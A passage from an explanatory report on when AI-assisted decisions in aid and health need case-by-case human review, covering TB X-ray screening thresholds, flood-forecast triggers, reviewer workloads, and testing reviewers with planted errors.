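| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors improved while they had the tool. After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change in either group between the first period and the last. The result is reassuring but doesn't rule out a loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval runs from a fall of about five percentage points to a rise of about two. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the final period, too few to show much about each of them.

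AI might even help beginners learn. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with a detection tool later had better results, although this retrospective study included only six doctors. Together, the three studies make loss of skill a reasonable worry but do not establish it, even in colonoscopy.

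Applying these findings to aid work requires a further inference. The doctors in Poland had usually learned to find growths before the AI arrived. A caseworker who joins a programme that has always ranked families by formula may never have judged a household's poverty without a score, so she may never acquire the skill that the doctors risked losing. Rotation could make this worse if new arrivals learn the job from colleagues who have also only ever worked with the score.

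A reviewer on a longer posting hears about more of the tool's errors, but she also has more time to lose skill by relying on it. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how much of the work she still does herself. The colonoscopy studies can't settle this, because they measured how well doctors found growths on their own, not whether they noticed growths the AI had missed.

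## When can a decision go ahead without a human reviewing each case?

A decision can go ahead without case-by-case review when the software does one narrow task about as well as the available staff, someone has measured its accuracy locally, and people can still catch its mistakes or cope with the consequences. Programmes that use software to read chest X-rays for tuberculosis, or flood forecasts to release aid money, come close to meeting these conditions. Decisions to refuse a family aid or choose a patient's treatment mostly don't meet them.

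### The case against reviewing everything

In many places nobody qualified is available to do the review. Suppose a mobile team X-rays 200 people a day for tuberculosis, and the region's only radiologist can read 50 films a day. After ten days, 1,500 people are waiting for a result, some of them are infecting their families, and the team has moved on to another district. Requiring the radiologist to read every film would not make those people safer.

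Waiting for review can also do harm, even where reviewers are available. For example, a family that needs cash to move its animals before a river floods will benefit little if the payment is approved the day after the flood.

One argument for skipping case-by-case review is that a reviewer can lower accuracy, as the error-rate formula at the start showed. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) examines how often this happens. It pools 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports each difference in performance as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages divided by the spread of the scores. A *g* of 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.5 is medium.

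| Performance of human and AI together, compared with | Effect (*g*) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| The human alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two, where that was the human | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The better of the two, where that was the AI | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

AI usually improved people's results, but adding a person to an AI that was more accurate than them usually made its results worse. One set of experiments in the analysis tested an AI that was 73% accurate at each of two tasks. People spotted fake hotel reviews 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better by always accepting its answer. Similar participants identified birds correctly 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to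 trust their own answer. If that is right, a reviewer is most useful where staff are better than the tool, and there will be fewer such tasks as tools improve.

The analysis supports removing reviewers less strongly than its headline result suggests. Results varied enormously between experiments, and many participants were crowdworkers or students who couldn't examine a patient or visit a village. The comparison also uses whichever performed better, the human alone or the AI alone, but an agency has to choose between them before it knows which is better. A clinic that has never tested its tool locally can't tell whether its work is more like the hotel review task or the bird task.

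Later experiments mostly fit the pattern, including those in Pakistan and Sweden, where the AI alone did better than the people using it. The evidence on interfaces has shifted a little. Vaccaro and colleagues found that showing the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average, but the cues in the second Pakistan trial helped. A new meta-analysis that covers current models is still needed.

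In over 95% of the systems Vaccaro and colleagues examined, a human made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the job in advance. Their results were slightly positive (*g* of 0.22) but far too uncertain to show a benefit. Tuberculosis screening divides the job this way on a much larger scale.

### Reading chest X-rays for tuberculosis

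About 10.8 million people fell ill with tuberculosis in 2023, and some 2.7 million of them were undiagnosed or unreported, according to *Clinical evaluation of computer-aided digital x-ray detection of pulmonary tuberculosis* (Scott, Perumal and colleagues, 2025). Many have no symptoms, so health programmes look for them with chest X-rays. Computer-aided detection software gives each X-ray an abnormality score, from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 100 depending on the product. The score rises with the likelihood of tuberculosis but isn't a probability, so 0.5 doesn't mean a 50% chance.

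The programme chooses a threshold score, and staff ask anyone who scores above it to cough up sputum for a laboratory test, such as Xpert, which detects the bacteria's genetic material. People who score below it usually go home. A clinician starts treatment only after the laboratory test.

In 2021 WHO recommended that programmes may use software that reads chest X-rays for tuberculosis "in place of human readers" for people aged 15 and over. The recommendation is conditional and rests on low-certainty evidence. WHO's *3.2.1 Summary of the evidence and rationale* reports that its expert panel compared three products, each set to catch 90% of tuberculosis cases, with human readers of the same films. The performance of both varied a lot between settings, and their ranges overlapped so much that the panel saw little difference. The human readers may also have been more skilled than the general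 practitioners who read X-rays in many clinics, in which case the comparison understates how well the software would perform relative to those practitioners.

WHO has since updated its list of products, and EATG's *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025) reports that six met WHO's standards after an independent evaluation. WHO still does not recommend the software for children under 15, and it repeats that people who screen positive need a confirmatory test before treatment.

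The software's accuracy is measured by its sensitivity, the share of people with tuberculosis whom it flags, and its specificity, the share of people without the disease whom it clears. The table combines figures from *Comparing different versions of computer-aided detection products when reading chest X-rays*, which used films from Bangladesh; from Scott and colleagues in South Africa; and from *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds* (Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues, 2025), which covers 52,835 people screened in Uganda.

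| Country | Reader | Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | Radiologists | none | 88.2% | 62.8% |
| Bangladesh | CAD4TB, version 6 | 64 of 100 | 88.3% | 64.1% |
| Bangladesh | CAD4TB, version 7 | 58 of 100 | 88.2% | 76.0% |
| South Africa | CAD4TB, version 7 | 5 of 100 | 90% | 44.9% |
| Uganda | qXR, version 3.2 | 0.5 of 1 | 79.1% | 94.8% |
| Uganda | qXR, version 3.2 | 0.1 of 1 | 89.9% | 83.6% |

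In Bangladesh, the newer software referred far fewer healthy people for a test than radiologists did, while catching the same share of the sick. But the same version of CAD4TB did much worse in South Africa, where it would have referred more than half of the healthy people. This was partly because most participants in the South African study had symptoms, risk factors or an abnormal X-ray, which makes healthy people harder to rule out. The software was also less accurate for people with HIV and for people without symptoms. A programme that relied on the Bangladeshi figures in South Africa would have run out of sputum tests quickly.

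### Where people still decide

Staff in Uganda made the most important decision when they set the threshold, before the software read a given X-ray. They started with the manufacturer's threshold of 0.5, lowered it to 0.2 after a month, and lowered it again to 0.1 four months later, partly because they had spare laboratory capacity.

Suppose a team screens 10,000 people and 80 have tuberculosis, which is close to the rate in the study. Based on the study's accuracy figures, at a threshold of 0.5 the software would miss 17 of the 80 and refer about 520 healthy people for a sputum test. At 0.1 it would miss eight and refer about 1,630 healthy people. Someone has to judge whether finding nine more patients is worth roughly 1,100 more negative tests. A radiologist looking at one film can't make that judgement, because it depends on the laboratory's capacity and the budget.

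Nguyen, Le-Quy and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection*, treat the threshold as a decision for the programme and want staff to check the software again after each substantial update. On X-rays from Bangladesh, CAD4TB needed a threshold of 64 in version 6 but 58 in version 7 to match the radiologists. A clinic that installed the update and kept the old threshold would miss more patients, with no obvious sign that something had changed.

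The sputum test can identify healthy people whom the software wrongly flagged, but not sick people whom it missed, because people with low scores never get the test. In Uganda, 83% of participants scored below 0.1, and the researchers did not ask them for sputum. The 89.9% sensitivity in the table is therefore based on an estimate, drawn from another Ugandan study, that 0.1% of them would have tested positive. If the true figure were 0.3%, sensitivity would fall to 74.5%. A programme that wants to know how many patients it misses has to test some of the people its software cleared.

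Removing the human reader can also mean missing other diseases. The software that WHO's panel assessed looks only for tuberculosis, while a radiologist reading the same film might notice a tumour. This matters less where no radiologist would have read the film anyway.

Despite its weak results in South Africa, the software may still be the better choice for a programme that can't afford to test everyone. Scott and colleagues estimated that using it to choose who gets an Xpert test would cut the cost of finding and treating each patient by 20% to 53%, compared with testing everyone, although it would find fewer patients.

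### Money released by a flood forecast

Some aid agencies also use anticipatory action, in which they agree before a disaster which forecast will trigger payments and what partners will do with the money. The forecast does not have to come from AI, but the oversight question is the same because no official reassesses the case when the forecast reaches the agreed threshold.

In 2020, OCHA, the UN's humanitarian coordination office, ran a pilot for floods on the Jamuna River in Bangladesh, covering five highly vulnerable districts. *Anticipatory Humanitarian Action. Pilot 2020 Monsoon floods in Bangladesh* sets out a two-stage trigger. Agencies would prepare when the first stage was reached, based on the forecast flow of water past the Bahadurabad gauging station, and act when the second was reached. The Centre for Humanitarian Data, part of OCHA, explains that the first stage used forecasts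 from GloFAS, a global flood model, and the second used forecasts from Bangladesh's own Flood Forecasting and Warning Centre. The UN's emergency fund, CERF, had committed over $5 million.

The dates in Centre for Disaster Protection's *Anticipatory action for monsoon flooding in Bangladesh* show how much of the deciding happened in advance:

- On 25 June, the UN's resident coordinator and the heads of its agencies in Bangladesh endorsed the plan.
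- On 26 June, the Emergency Relief Coordinator, who heads OCHA, approved it.
- On 4 July, the forecast crossed the readiness trigger, which automatically released money to the agencies.
- On 11 July, full activation followed.

OCHA had a little over two months to get everyone to agree to the plan. The readiness trigger gave about ten days' warning. If the agencies had started negotiating when the forecast arrived, the flood would probably have been over before they agreed.

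Speed was one reason to limit discretion, and another was to change what happens if nobody makes a decision. *How Can Anticipatory Action Reach Scale and Sustainability?* points out that a trigger makes action the default. An official who has to approve each payment has reason to wait for a more certain forecast, because more people will notice money spent on a flood that never came than help that arrived a week late. Agreeing on the trigger beforehand removes the temptation to wait.

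The designers still had to face false alarms. *Anticipatory Action Pilot 2020 Trigger Analysis Bangladesh* lists, among the questions disaster managers need to answer, how often they will "act in vain". The standard way to think about this is to compare the cost of acting, *C*, with the loss that acting prevents if the disaster comes, *L*. Acting is worthwhile when the probability of the disaster, *p*, is high enough that:

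p × L > C

Suppose early help costs $50 per family and prevents $150 of losses if the river floods. Helping early makes sense whenever the chance of a flood is above one in three. At a 40% chance, helping 1,000 families costs $50,000 and prevents $60,000 of losses on average, even though there is no flood six times out of ten. A false alarm wastes less if the help is cash, since a poor family can still spend it. But the UN's Central Emergency Response Fund (CERF) can't spend the same money on another emergency.

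The second forecast was a check on the first. If the Bangladeshi centre had not predicted a severe flood, the agencies would already have had their readiness money, but the full activation would not have followed. It is less clear which official, if any, could have stopped the payments once a forecast had crossed the threshold. A framework should settle this in advance and let officials stop payments only on narrow grounds, such as a broken gauge. A general power to reconsider would bring back the delay that the trigger was meant to remove.

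OCHA's *Anticipatory Action Framework* (2025) records a second activation in 2024 and claims valuable results from both. OCHA also has a cyclone framework for Bangladesh, with about $8 million in prearranged funding. In both frameworks, the trigger determines when and where to act, but agencies still have to choose which families in a district get help, and they can leave out families who need it.

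### Testing the conditions on harder decisions

Five conditions make these two uses defensible. The table applies them to refusals of aid and advice on treatment as well.

| Condition | Tuberculosis X-rays | Flood trigger | Refusing aid | Treatment advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow task | One disease on one kind of film | One river | Poverty, guessed from many traits | Almost any illness |
| Accuracy measured locally | Yes, if the programme calibrates | Only against past floods, which are few | Seldom | In a few clinics |
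| A later check | Sputum test, for people flagged | Second forecast | Only if the family appeals | Often only if the patient gets worse |
| Cheap or reversible error | False alarms, yes; missed patients, no | Mostly | No | Often not |
| People control the threshold | Yes | Yes, before the season | Yes, though the budget largely sets it | No single threshold exists |

Tuberculosis screening doesn't fully meet the fourth condition, because a missed patient may become seriously ill and infect others, and that harm can't be reversed. The software is still justified because human readers miss about as many patients, and because in many places the alternative is no screening at all. The condition should therefore be qualified to say that a serious error can be acceptable if it is no more common than it would be under the realistic alternative. That alternative has to be the one available where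 the software is used, so a hospital with three good radiologists can't justify its software by pointing to a village with none.

Decisions to refuse aid meet almost none of the conditions for going ahead without human review, because eligibility formulas miss many poor families and usually only families who appeal have their cases checked again. For a European charity, a refusal with no human involved would probably also conflict with Article 22 of the GDPR.

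A programme could automatically accept households whose scores put them well within the eligible range, and have its reviewers focus on refusals, where a mistake can leave a family without food. If 4,000 of 10,000 applicants were clear acceptances, reviewers who would have had ten minutes per case would have nearly 17 for each of the rest. The programme should still check a sample of the automatic acceptances, because when the budget is fixed, each wrong one takes a place from another family.

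Those reviewers would still need fresh information, for example from a home visit, because a signature on the file alone adds very little.

Treatment advice should not go ahead without human review, mainly because the task is so broad. A tool can be excellent on malaria and poor on heart defects, and a single accuracy figure doesn't show the difference. A wrong drug can also injure a patient before anyone checks again. Staff shortages are a serious counterargument, since a village with no clinician may have to choose between unreviewed advice and none. But the Nigerian study found an even mix of helpful and unhelpful recommendations, which is too weak a record to justify letting a model prescribe alone.

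Some clinical decisions are narrow enough to go ahead without a doctor approving each one. For example, software could tell a health worker to refer any infant whose oxygen level is below a limit set by local doctors. Like the tuberculosis software, it would send people to a human. An unnecessary referral would make a family travel, which can be expensive, but the hospital would examine the child before treating her.

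### Dignity and accountability

The argument from dignity that Crootof, Kaminski and Price make applies to accurate decisions too, because someone who loses her income may feel she is owed a hearing even if the formula was right.

This objection is much stronger for refusals than for screening. A tuberculosis score involves no judgement about whether a person deserves anything, and a health worker is there to explain why the person should give a sputum sample. A refusal rejects a family's claim to help, and Mariam in Jordan needed someone who could listen to her explanation about the car and act on it. A more accurate formula would lead to fewer wrongful refusals, but the families still wrongly refused would need someone who could do the same for them.

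A hearing afterwards could meet the same objection without a human reviewing every case beforehand. It would cost far less because most accepted families won't ask for one. The hearing has to come before the aid stops, or soon after, and the official has to be able to change the result. The 2026 cash round for refugees in Lebanon offered no appeals, so it would not meet these requirements however accurate its formula was.

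Someone can also be held accountable for a decision without a human reviewing each case. Removing a token reviewer takes away a convenient person to blame, but responsibility stays with whoever chose the tool and the threshold. In Bangladesh, the Emergency Relief Coordinator approved the flood plan before the money was released. A tuberculosis programme can likewise name the manager who chose a threshold of 0.5 instead of 0.1 and publish her reasons. This matters because the nine extra patients missed in the example above went home believing they were healthy, so they can't hold her to account themselves.

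## How can an organisation design oversight and test that it works?

An organisation can design oversight by first identifying the errors that would hurt people, then working out who could catch them. It can test the oversight by planting known errors and checking whether the reviewers catch them. An agency that starts by appointing a reviewer may discover later that she never sees the most dangerous errors.

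In a hypothetical nutrition programme, two mobile teams measure 6,000 children a month across a district. Health assistants type in each child's age, weight, height, arm circumference and recent illnesses, and an AI tool flags 1,200 children as probably needing treatment for severe malnutrition. A nurse on each team reviews the flagged children, and the other 4,800 go home.

### Six steps, in order

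1. Write down the errors that would do harm. The tool can flag a child who is well, which wastes therapeutic food, or clear a severely malnourished child, who may die.
2. For each error, name someone who could detect it and the information she would need. The nurse can catch a needless flag by measuring the child again. Nobody can catch a wrong clearance yet, because those children have gone home.
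3. Give that person the authority to change the result, and give someone the authority to stop the tool.
4. Set the review load, using the time a case really takes and the hours staff really have.
5. Test whether reviewers catch errors, before launch and regularly afterwards.
6. Decide in advance which results would make the programme stop using the tool, and what staff would do instead.

The second step shows that the nurses' review in this programme protects the food budget more than the children, so the programme also needs a check on the children the tool cleared.

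Gaube and colleagues offer five questions that help with the second and third steps: is the information available to the overseer, will she notice it, can she interpret it, is she able to act, and is the action feasible at that moment? They also tried a template for documenting oversight in four fields, including medical diagnosis and hiring. In the hiring case, writing down the roles showed a risk that two overseers would each leave a problem to the other.

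EDPS (2026) says oversight should be proportionate to the risk, so a low-risk tool, such as one that drafts meeting notes, doesn't need all of these measures.

### How many reviewers does it take?

Reviewing 1,200 flagged cases a month at 10 minutes each takes 200 hours. Someone on a 40-hour week works about 173 hours a month before leave, meetings and travel. If 120 of those hours are left for review, the programme needs 1.7 reviewers, which in practice means two. A single nurse would have to cut each review to six minutes or leave 480 cases unreviewed each month.

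The 10 minutes should come from timing a competent reviewer on real cases. In simulations that *For the record* summarises, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes just to edit an AI-drafted note, without re-examining the patient. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which is about software, suggests comparing the median review time with the time available and tracking queue length.

Reviewers who get too many cases may still try to check them all. In the workshops behind *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, participants had 20 minutes to check an AI's marks on 82 exam answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many checked every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for the AI's known weaknesses and checking borderline cases. The workshops recorded how people felt about each approach, so they can't show that targeted checking catches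 more errors.

An organisation that is short of reviewers has three choices. The first is to use the tool less widely. If the nutrition programme has only one nurse, it could keep the tool on her team, where 600 flagged cases take 100 hours to review, and have the other team work without it.

The programme can also set the level of review by risk. Suppose one nurse has to cover both teams, and 400 of the 1,200 flagged children are infants or have conflicting measurements. Reviewing those 400 takes 67 hours and reviewing a random quarter of the other 800 takes 33 more, which leaves her 20 hours for other checks. The 600 children she doesn't review get the treatment the tool recommended, which wastes some food but leaves none of them untreated. Mahanta and Johnson describe a similar approach at Data Friendly Space, whose crisis summariser can route output to different levels of review depending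 on the stakes. The programme should identify high-risk cases by traits it chose beforehand. If it reviews only cases where the tool's confidence is low, it will miss the errors the tool makes with high confidence.

The remaining option is to suspend the tool, which is only safe if staff can still do the job without it. *Human review*, from the UK's data protection regulator (the ICO), includes a fallback among its options, with an agreed period for using it while developers fix the problem. Staff also make mistakes without the tool, so suspending it isn't automatically the cautious option.

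### Why an override rate says little

Whether a reviewer overrides 2% of outputs or 30%, she may be doing excellent work or almost none, depending on how often the tool is wrong and which outputs she overrides. The table gives four invented cases, each with 1,000 outputs.

| Override rate | Tool's wrong outputs | Wrong outputs caught | Correct outputs rejected | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
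| 2%, good review | 20 | 18 (90%) | 2 (0.2%) | 4 |
| 2%, poor review | 200 | 20 (10%) | 0 | 180 |
| 30%, good review | 300 | 280 (93%) | 20 (3%) | 40 |
| 30%, poor review | 50 | 25 (50%) | 275 (29%) | 300 |

Real correction rates vary just as widely. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey that included 141 British general practitioners who use AI to write their notes, 41% said they corrected nearly all of the notes and 16% said they corrected 10% or less. Some may have better software, some may be fussier about wording, and some may not be reading carefully, but it's impossible to tell from the rates alone which of these explains the difference.

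*Builder, Defender, Breaker* says that someone who never overrides a tool with a known error rate isn't reviewing. That is a fair test over a long period but not a short one. If the tool errs in 1% of cases, there is about a 60% chance that 50 cases in a row contain no errors. An override rate of zero is a good reason to look at individual cases, but it doesn't show whether anyone is reviewing them.

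Override rates are much more informative when split by whether the output was wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) demonstrates this with workers on an American child-welfare hotline, who used a risk score to help decide which calls to pass on for investigation. The software miscalculated some of the scores. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers passed on almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, but only about 30% of the others. They couldn't see the correct score, so they must have used other information. This is some of the best field evidence that staff with their own sources of information can notice a wrong output. They didn't notice every time, though. They still passed on 57% of the calls that the software wrongly marked as ones they had to pass on, although some of those calls may have deserved investigation.

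### Four better measures

- **Catch rate:** the share of wrong outputs that reviewers correct.
- **False rejection rate:** the share of correct outputs that reviewers reject.
- **Time per case:** the median, and also the fastest reviews, since a nurse who averages 10 minutes may approve the last 20 cases of the day in seconds.
- **Outcome after appeal:** how often staff reverse a decision when someone challenges it, how long that takes, and whether the person then gets the help.

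A low rate of reversals on appeal can mean that the original decisions were right or that the appeals process rejects nearly everyone. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends also checking afterwards whether reviewers were able to change outcomes. For example, a nurse may correctly override a child's clearance after the family has already left.

Improving one of the first two measures tends to worsen the other, so the organisation has to decide how many false rejections it will accept to catch one more error. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports tests in which AI models, not people, did the checking. When the models received a detailed record of how the work was done, the share of errors they missed fell from 1.4% to zero, but the share of sound work they wrongly rejected rose from 39% to 60%. With 500 flawed items and 500 sound ones, that means seven fewer missed errors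 and 105 more false rejections, so the change is worthwhile only if a missed error does at least 15 times as much harm as a false rejection. A nutrition programme looking for starving children would probably accept that trade-off, but an office checking its meeting notes wouldn't.

### Planting errors

To measure a catch rate, an organisation can plant seeded errors (known wrong outputs) among other cases, as the researchers in Pakistan did. The number it needs comes from a standard formula, where *p* is the catch rate and *m* is the margin of error:

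n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

The value 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. The organisation doesn't know *p* in advance, so it uses 0.5, which requires the largest sample. For a margin of 10 percentage points, it needs 96 seeded errors. It needs only 24 for a margin of 20 points, and 385 for a margin of 5 points. If the two nurses catch 77 of 96, their catch rate is about 80%, and the true rate is probably between 72% and 88%.

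That figure is for the whole team. Each nurse has seen only 48 of the errors, so her own result has a margin of error of up to 14 percentage points. One person's score on a smaller test is very imprecise. The American fingerprint tests in *Psychometric Analysis of Forensic Examiner Behavior* (2019) have 10 to 12 items each, and an examiner who gets 10 of 12 right could have a true accuracy rate anywhere from about 52% to 98%.

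The test also needs correct outputs, because a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every planted error. The correct outputs should outnumber the errors, since reviewers who expect half the cases to be wrong will check more carefully than they would in their normal work.

Other sectors have used planted cases for years. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), medical laboratories must process test samples alongside those of real patients, without being told the known results, or face sanctions. Airport scanners insert images of weapons into pictures of real luggage, and *A Reference Architecture for Plausible Threat Image Projection* (2020) cites research in which this made screeners more vigilant and improved detection. It is reasonable to expect a similar benefit for nurses and caseworkers, although this evidence comes from baggage screening.

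The planted errors have to be believable. The airport software looks for empty space in a scanned bag where a weapon could fit. In the nutrition programme, an arm measurement of 900 mm would be too obviously wrong to be a useful test, but typing 121 mm instead of 112 is an easy mistake to make. The tool's own past errors are the best source of errors to plant.

Testers should plant omissions as well as false statements. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports that an audit of 50 AI-written drafts found six omissions and only one invented item. *For the record* notes that omissions may be particularly hard to spot, because the reader has to notice that something is missing. A test that plants only false statements could therefore overstate how well reviewers catch errors. The omissions in the audit were probably minor, since physicians writing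 their own notes left out the same items 58% of the time.

### Keeping planted errors away from real people

A planted error that reaches a real child could do exactly the harm that the test is supposed to prevent. These safeguards would make that very unlikely:

- Testers use invented or closed cases and never alter the output for a real patient or household.
- The test runs in a separate copy of the software that can't send messages, order medicines or release money. *A Secure User Interface for Preclinical Evaluation of AI* makes the same case for testing AI that handles messages from patients.
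- If test cases go into the live queue instead, each carries a hidden marker that blocks any real action, and someone other than the reviewer checks every day that all of them have come out again.
- The reviewer learns the answer straight after deciding, so that she doesn't apply a false lesson to the next patient.
- Staff know that tests take place, and managers use the results to fix workloads and training before they consider blaming anyone.
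- Testing stops during a surge in patients, because it takes up time that real cases need.

Testing reviewers on a separate copy of the queue is safer than using the live queue but less realistic. Reviewers know they are taking a test and will probably concentrate harder, so the organisation should treat the result as the best performance it can expect on an ordinary day.

Another weakness of invented cases is that the nurse has no child to measure again. The tester can instead hold back the true measurements and give them to her only if she asks, which shows whether she would have checked. In the same way, a colleague could play a family on the telephone. The ICO suggests similar "mystery shopping" exercises that use deliberately misleading information.

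### Checking the cases nobody flagged

Seeded errors show how reviewers handle the cases they see. To find severely malnourished children among the 4,800 children the tool cleared, staff have to remeasure a random sample. The person remeasuring should not see the tool's output or have taken the first measurements.

If staff check *n* cases and find no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. If they check 100 children and find no misses, the rate could be as high as 3%, or 144 missed children a month. If they check 600 and find none, it could be as high as 0.5%, or 24 a month.

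### Which measures have evidence behind them?

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) observes that most work on human oversight consists of controlled studies of artificial tasks or conceptual argument. The same is true of the evidence for most measures an agency might adopt. The confidence signals were tested in a randomised trial with physicians in Pakistan, but the five measures below rest mostly on argument or on work in other fields.

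| Measure | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Judging before seeing the AI's output | Experiments in other fields; it may also make people doubt correct outputs |
| Second review | Argument, and one error in a hospital audit |
| Escalation to national staff | One case, from the tool's developer |
| Failure log for each successor | Argument, and practice proposed for AI companies |
| Retraining after model updates | Good evidence that updates change tools, little that retraining helps |

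**Judging first** should keep the AI's answer from influencing how the reviewer first reads the case, but she may still change her mind wrongly once she sees it. In the dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues, physicians answered alone first and still gave up 17 of 48 correct answers when the model was wrong. They might have given up more if they had seen the model's answer at the start, but the experiment had no such group. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato and colleagues, 2022) compared the two orders among veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who gave a provisional judgement first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, so judging first may help reviewers catch more errors but also lead them to reject more correct answers. It also leaves a record of the reviewer's initial judgement, so a programme can count how often the AI changed her mind and check whether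 it should have. Judging first is slow, so a programme could require it only for high-risk cases or a random sample.

Two reviewers who each catch 60% of errors would together catch 84% if their misses were independent. They would probably catch fewer, because a nurse is more likely to miss an error that another nurse has missed. The second review also doubles the work to 400 hours a month, and if either nurse can override the tool, a 3% rate of false rejections becomes nearly 6%. The hospital audit offers slight evidence for a second review. Five of six physicians removed the invented item, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied, from their notes. The least experienced physician did not, and a second reader would probably have corrected that note, but this was a single error. Two reviewers may also rely on each other, so a second review makes most sense for a few dangerous decisions,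 such as overriding a flag and sending the child home.

The main evidence for **escalation to national staff** is a case in Myanmar in which a local information unit recognised propaganda. Mahanta and Johnson add that Data Friendly Space often reviews output with local and national responders before publication. Escalation will achieve little, though, if national staff can only advise. They should be able to hold a decision until someone has answered their objection.

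A failure log could preserve what each reviewer learns. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies record each defect in AI-generated work, its severity, whether a person had reviewed the work, and when the defect was found. An aid programme could use the same fields and add the software version and the fix. An entry from malnutrition screening might read: "The child's arm measurement of 112 mm was typed as 121 mm, so the tool cleared the child. The nurse had not reviewed the result. An audit found the error six days later. Severity: serious. The tablet now requires staff to enter the measurement twice." A new reviewer may not read 50 entries, so she should judge 20 of the old cases before she sees the answers. Her judgements would also give the programme a rough idea of what she would miss.

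An organisation might retrain reviewers after an update because a new version can behave differently, as the tuberculosis software did when the right threshold changed between versions. It is less clear that another training session helps, and Sterz and colleagues note that the benefits of training overseers seem inconsistent. Rerunning the seeded test before the update goes live is a better first step, because if reviewers catch fewer errors than before, the programme will know what to train them on. The old test cases may need replacing, since the new version may make different errors.

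### A plan for a programme whose lead changes every six months

Suppose the nutrition programme's lead is an international manager who leaves after six months, while the two nurses and a district nutrition officer are national staff who stay for years. The plan therefore gives the national staff the jobs that depend on remembering what happened earlier in the programme.

The programme ranks clearing a child who needs treatment as its worst error. Any child with an arm circumference under 115 mm or swelling in both feet, two standard signs of severe malnutrition, gets treatment whatever the tool recommends. The nurse measures every flagged child again, and she writes down her own judgement before looking at the tool's reasons.

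**Authority.** Either nurse can overrule the tool for any child. Before sending a flagged child home, she calls the other nurse or the officer. The officer and the lead can each pause the tool alone, but both must agree to restart it, so that a donor can't simply pressure a new lead into restarting it.

**Hours.** Each nurse has 120 hours a month, and the plan uses all of them:

| Monthly task | Hours |
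|---|---|
| Review 1,200 flagged children, 10 minutes each | 200 |
| Measure 100 cleared children again, 15 minutes each | 25 |
| Judge 48 test cases, 16 of them wrong, 10 minutes each | 8 |
| Keep the failure log and prepare handovers | 7 |
| Total | 240 |

The nurses swap teams on some days so that each can measure children the other team has cleared. If one nurse is away, the other covers both teams and prioritises reviews by risk.

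**The six-month cycle.** In her first week, the new lead judges 20 cases from the failure log and reviews the answers with the officer. Each month the officer reports the four measures to her. When the supplier updates the model, the nurses repeat the test cases before any child's result depends on the new version. By the end of the sixth month the nurses have judged 96 planted errors, enough to estimate their catch rate to within 10 percentage points. The outgoing lead and the officer use that estimate, the audit and the log to decide whether to keep the tool. The officer then takes the log to the next lead.

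**Stopping the tool.** Either of them pauses it if any of these things happens:

- The nurses catch eight or fewer of the month's 16 planted errors.
- The audit finds two or more severely malnourished children among the 100 whom the tool had cleared.
- A cleared child dies of malnutrition or needs hospital treatment for it.
- The supplier changes the model without warning, or no trained reviewer is available.

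The limit of eight allows for bad luck. If the nurses really catch 80% of errors, their count will fall to eight or below in fewer than one month in 100. A stricter limit of 11 would needlessly pause the tool about one month in five.

During a pause, the teams use arm tapes and paper weight charts. The assistants practise with these one day a month so that they don't have to relearn the method in an emergency. The officer also writes down what would have to change before the teams use the tool again, and tells families about the pause, as McElhinney and colleagues advise.

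Under the plan, nurses still spend eight times as many hours on flagged children as on cleared ones, although wrongly clearing a child is worse than wrongly flagging one. Even if audits found no missed children for six months, the tool could still be missing up to 24 severely malnourished children a month. If the nurses treated the 300 most clear-cut flagged children without reviewing them first, they would free up 50 hours a month, enough to measure 200 more cleared children. Six months of audits with no missed children would then lower the upper limit to about eight a month, but some food would be wasted.
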